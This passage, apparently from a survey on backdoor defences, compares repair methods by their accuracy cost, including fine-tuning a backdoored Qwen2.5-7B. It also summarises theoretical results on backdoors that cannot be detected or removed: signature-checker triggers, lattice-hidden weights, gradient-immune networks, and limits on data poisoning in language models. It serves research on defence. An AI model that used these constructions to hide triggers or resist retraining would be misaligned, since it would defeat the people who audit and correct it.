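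They did not test NAD or contrastive repair, and they limited fine-tuning to five epochs because enough fine-tuning amounts to retraining the model. The overlap is also a disadvantage for the attacker, since the attack itself can lower accuracy. In the deer-to-horse case, accuracy fell from 94% to 89%.

### Strength settings and trade-off curves

Every repair has at least one setting that controls how much it changes the model. For fine-tuning it is mainly the learning rate, and for fine-pruning it is the share of neurons removed. NAD has the teacher's learning rate and the weight given to imitation, CleanCLIP has the weights on its two contrastive losses, and trigger inversion has the number of retraining steps.

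Plotting accuracy against attack success rate (ASR) for each value of the setting gives a trade-off curve. These points come from Xu and colleagues' tests on eight CIFAR-10 models with BadNets backdoors. The accuracy losses are averages over the successful repairs.

| Repair | Backdoors removed | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 2 of 8 | 1.17 points |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 8 of 8 | 4.28 points |
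| Fine-pruning, 10% of neurons | 3 of 8 | 0.57 points |
| Fine-pruning, 20% | 8 of 8 | 1.12 points |
| Fine-pruning, 30% | 8 of 8 | 2.08 points |
| Fine-pruning, 40% | 8 of 8 | 3.43 points |

A defender who could measure the ASR would stop pruning at 20%, since further pruning only lowers accuracy, but a real defender cannot measure it. In a larger set of 14 models, pruning 20% failed on four, while pruning 30% or 40% always worked. A cautious defender would therefore prune more than most models need, in effect giving up another one to two points of accuracy as a safety margin.

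In the same experiment on a language model, removing the backdoor reduced clean performance more. Xu and colleagues tried 17 fine-tuning settings on one backdoored copy of Qwen2.5-7B. Among the settings that brought the ASR below 5%, the smallest drop in MMLU score was 5.43 points. Six settings lowered the score less, but all of them left an ASR of at least 44%. The setting with the 5.43-point drop lowered the never-poisoned twin's score by about the same amount, 5.65 points. The loss therefore seems to come from fine-tuning hard enough to remove a backdoor, whether or not the model has one. Xu and colleagues treat these language-model tests as exploratory.

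The whole curve gets worse if the defender has too little clean data, guesses poorly about the trigger or faces more overlap. A repair is useful only if some point on its curve has both a low ASR and an accuracy the user can accept. NAD's collapse on ImageNet-1K is one point on its curve, measured at the default settings, and other settings may give a better one.

### Undetectable backdoors

More data or a better guess about the trigger would reduce these losses in clean performance. Other researchers have studied whether an attacker can make a backdoor impossible in principle to detect or to remove, and the answer is different for each.

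*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. One of its constructions uses digital signatures to plant a backdoor in any classifier. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures.

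The attacker adds a signature checker to the network. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the network's answer when the signature is valid. On a loan application, for example, the attacker might hide the signature in the last digits of the requested amount.

Without the secret key, even someone who has all the weights cannot efficiently find a single input on which the altered network differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

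The result limits what testing can detect. It also rules out trigger inversion for this backdoor, since finding a working trigger would mean forging a signature. Someone who reads the weights and recognises the signature checker can still delete it.

Another construction remains undetectable even to someone who inspects all the weights and training data, but it works only for special kinds of network. One kind classifies an input x by computing

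h(x) = sign( Σ_i w_i cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)) )

Training sets only the output weights w_i, while the vectors g_i and offsets b_i are random and stay fixed. The attacker replaces the g_i with vectors that look equally random but hide a secret key. Adding the key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a period. Because cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), this reverses the sign of every cosine and so of the sum, which changes the classification.

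Distinguishing these vectors from ordinary random ones would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm solves those problems. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one layer of random ReLU neurons. It assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a planted clique, a hidden group of points in a random graph that all connect to one another.

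Both constructions limit detection only. They also do not cover most networks in use, which train all their layers instead of leaving one random.

Another theorem in the same paper does limit removal. It shows that any network can be converted into one of similar size, with the same outputs and one more layer, on which gradient descent has no effect. The new network stores its weights so redundantly that changing any single one makes no difference.

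Suppose a network uses the median of three stored numbers, all equal to 5. Raising any one of them to 5.1 leaves the median at 5, so all three have zero gradient. Every gradient in the converted network is zero for every loss function, so neither fine-tuning nor the gradient-based training in NAD or contrastive repair would change it.

The theorem assumes that the attacker controls the weights and that the defender starts training from exactly those weights. It doesn't cover a defender who first adds noise to all of them, as Liu and colleagues suggested for fine-pruning. A defender would also notice that training had no effect. In 2022 it was an open question whether a backdoor could be both undetectable in the weights and resistant to gradient descent.

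Goldwasser and colleagues also analysed a defence that averages the model's answers over random points near each input. If the averaging radius σ is much larger than the change the trigger makes, the trigger has little effect. The defence does not need to detect the backdoor, but its error grows with σ, and its accuracy guarantee requires the true labels and the input distribution to vary smoothly. An attacker who uses a large enough trigger can force the defender to choose a radius that ruins the model's accuracy. The radius is the strength setting here, and the theory shows the same kind of trade-off as the experiments.

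### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a backdoor can sometimes be removed even if it is undetectable. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their methods only need to query the suspect model, without access to its weights.

Suppose the true labels follow the line h(x) = 2x + 1 and the model is right nearly everywhere, but an attacker has made it answer 50 instead of 3 at x = 1. The defender queries the model at two random points, say 4 and 6, and gets 9 and 13. The line through those two results gives the correct answer, 3, at x = 1. A few of the model's other answers may also be wrong, so the defender repeats this with new pairs of points and takes the median of the results. The defender never has to determine whether the model's own answer at x = 1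 was wrong.

With many input variables, the defender picks two random points on a line through the input. These points tend to lie far from the input and close to each other, so small errors in the model's outputs there become large when the defender extends the line back to the input. For n variables, the guarantee allows errors to grow by a factor of 20n. With 100 variables, the model must be accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs to guarantee an answer within 1 unit. The proof assumes that the true labels are close to a linear function and that inputs are spread evenly over a bounded, convex region. A version for polynomials of degree d allows errors to grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d.

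Another method produces a complete clean model. It applies when each input is a string of n values, all +1 or −1, and every such string is equally likely. Any function of these strings is a weighted sum of products of some of the inputs, such as x₁x₃. The method assumes that the true labels are close to a function in which every weight is either zero or at least τ in size. Shallow decision trees are one example. The defender then

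1. queries the suspect model to find which products have large weights;
2. estimates each weight from m trusted examples, as the average of y_i χ_S(x_i), where y_i is the label of example i and χ_S(x_i) is the value of the product;
3. builds a new model from those products and estimated weights.

The suspect model affects only which products are chosen, and all the weights come from trusted data. Any suspect model with a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)² almost certainly leads to the same list of products, so the attacker cannot influence the result.

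For some functions this is much faster than any known way of learning from examples alone. But nobody has shown that the true labels of photographs or texts have such a simple form, so the guarantees do not extend to the models in the rest of this literature.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that if the true labels have no pattern, any removal method that uses k trusted examples and q queries to the model can be replaced by ordinary learning from a number of examples proportional to k + q. In that case, removal has no real advantage over training a new model.

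This result assumes that the defender cannot see the weights, although Goldwasser and colleagues cite a similar one, based on cryptographic assumptions, for defenders who can. It does not show that removal is inefficient for any particular real task. But it does mean that no method can be efficient for every possible task, so an efficient repair has to exploit some structure in the task.

### Modern networks and poisoned data

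Eggen and colleagues based their attack on the 2022 construction for random ReLU networks and applied it to ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. The original proof does not apply to these networks because it depends on the attacker hiding a random direction among random weights. Training gives a modern network's weights a complicated structure, and the attack uses a direction the network has learned.

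The researchers conjecture that no practical test could distinguish an altered network from a normal one when the defender cannot train clean models for comparison. If they are right, this would limit detection. Their evidence on removal is purely experimental.

The cryptographic constructions also require a powerful attacker, who controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that someone who can only poison the training data through its labels cannot get the same protection. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule V that decides which inputs count as triggers, and plants it using a set S of labelled examples. A defender with an equally large set of such examples can run the same training procedure and use

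h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where B checks whether the backdoor responds to x. If training succeeds in planting the rule, h_S is a working copy of it, with the same error rates. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attack fails as well.

Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters were consistent with this result. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret key was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when recovering the key was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem.

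The theorem assumes that the defender knows the training procedure and can inspect the model. It does not cover attackers who also optimise the poisoned inputs against the secret rule. It is about reconstructing the trigger rule, so it does not directly settle whether a defender can detect or remove the backdoor.

The defender also needs examples labelled as triggered or untriggered, which may come from adversarial testing or records of past incidents. Most defenders in this literature have no such examples, and Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate problem.
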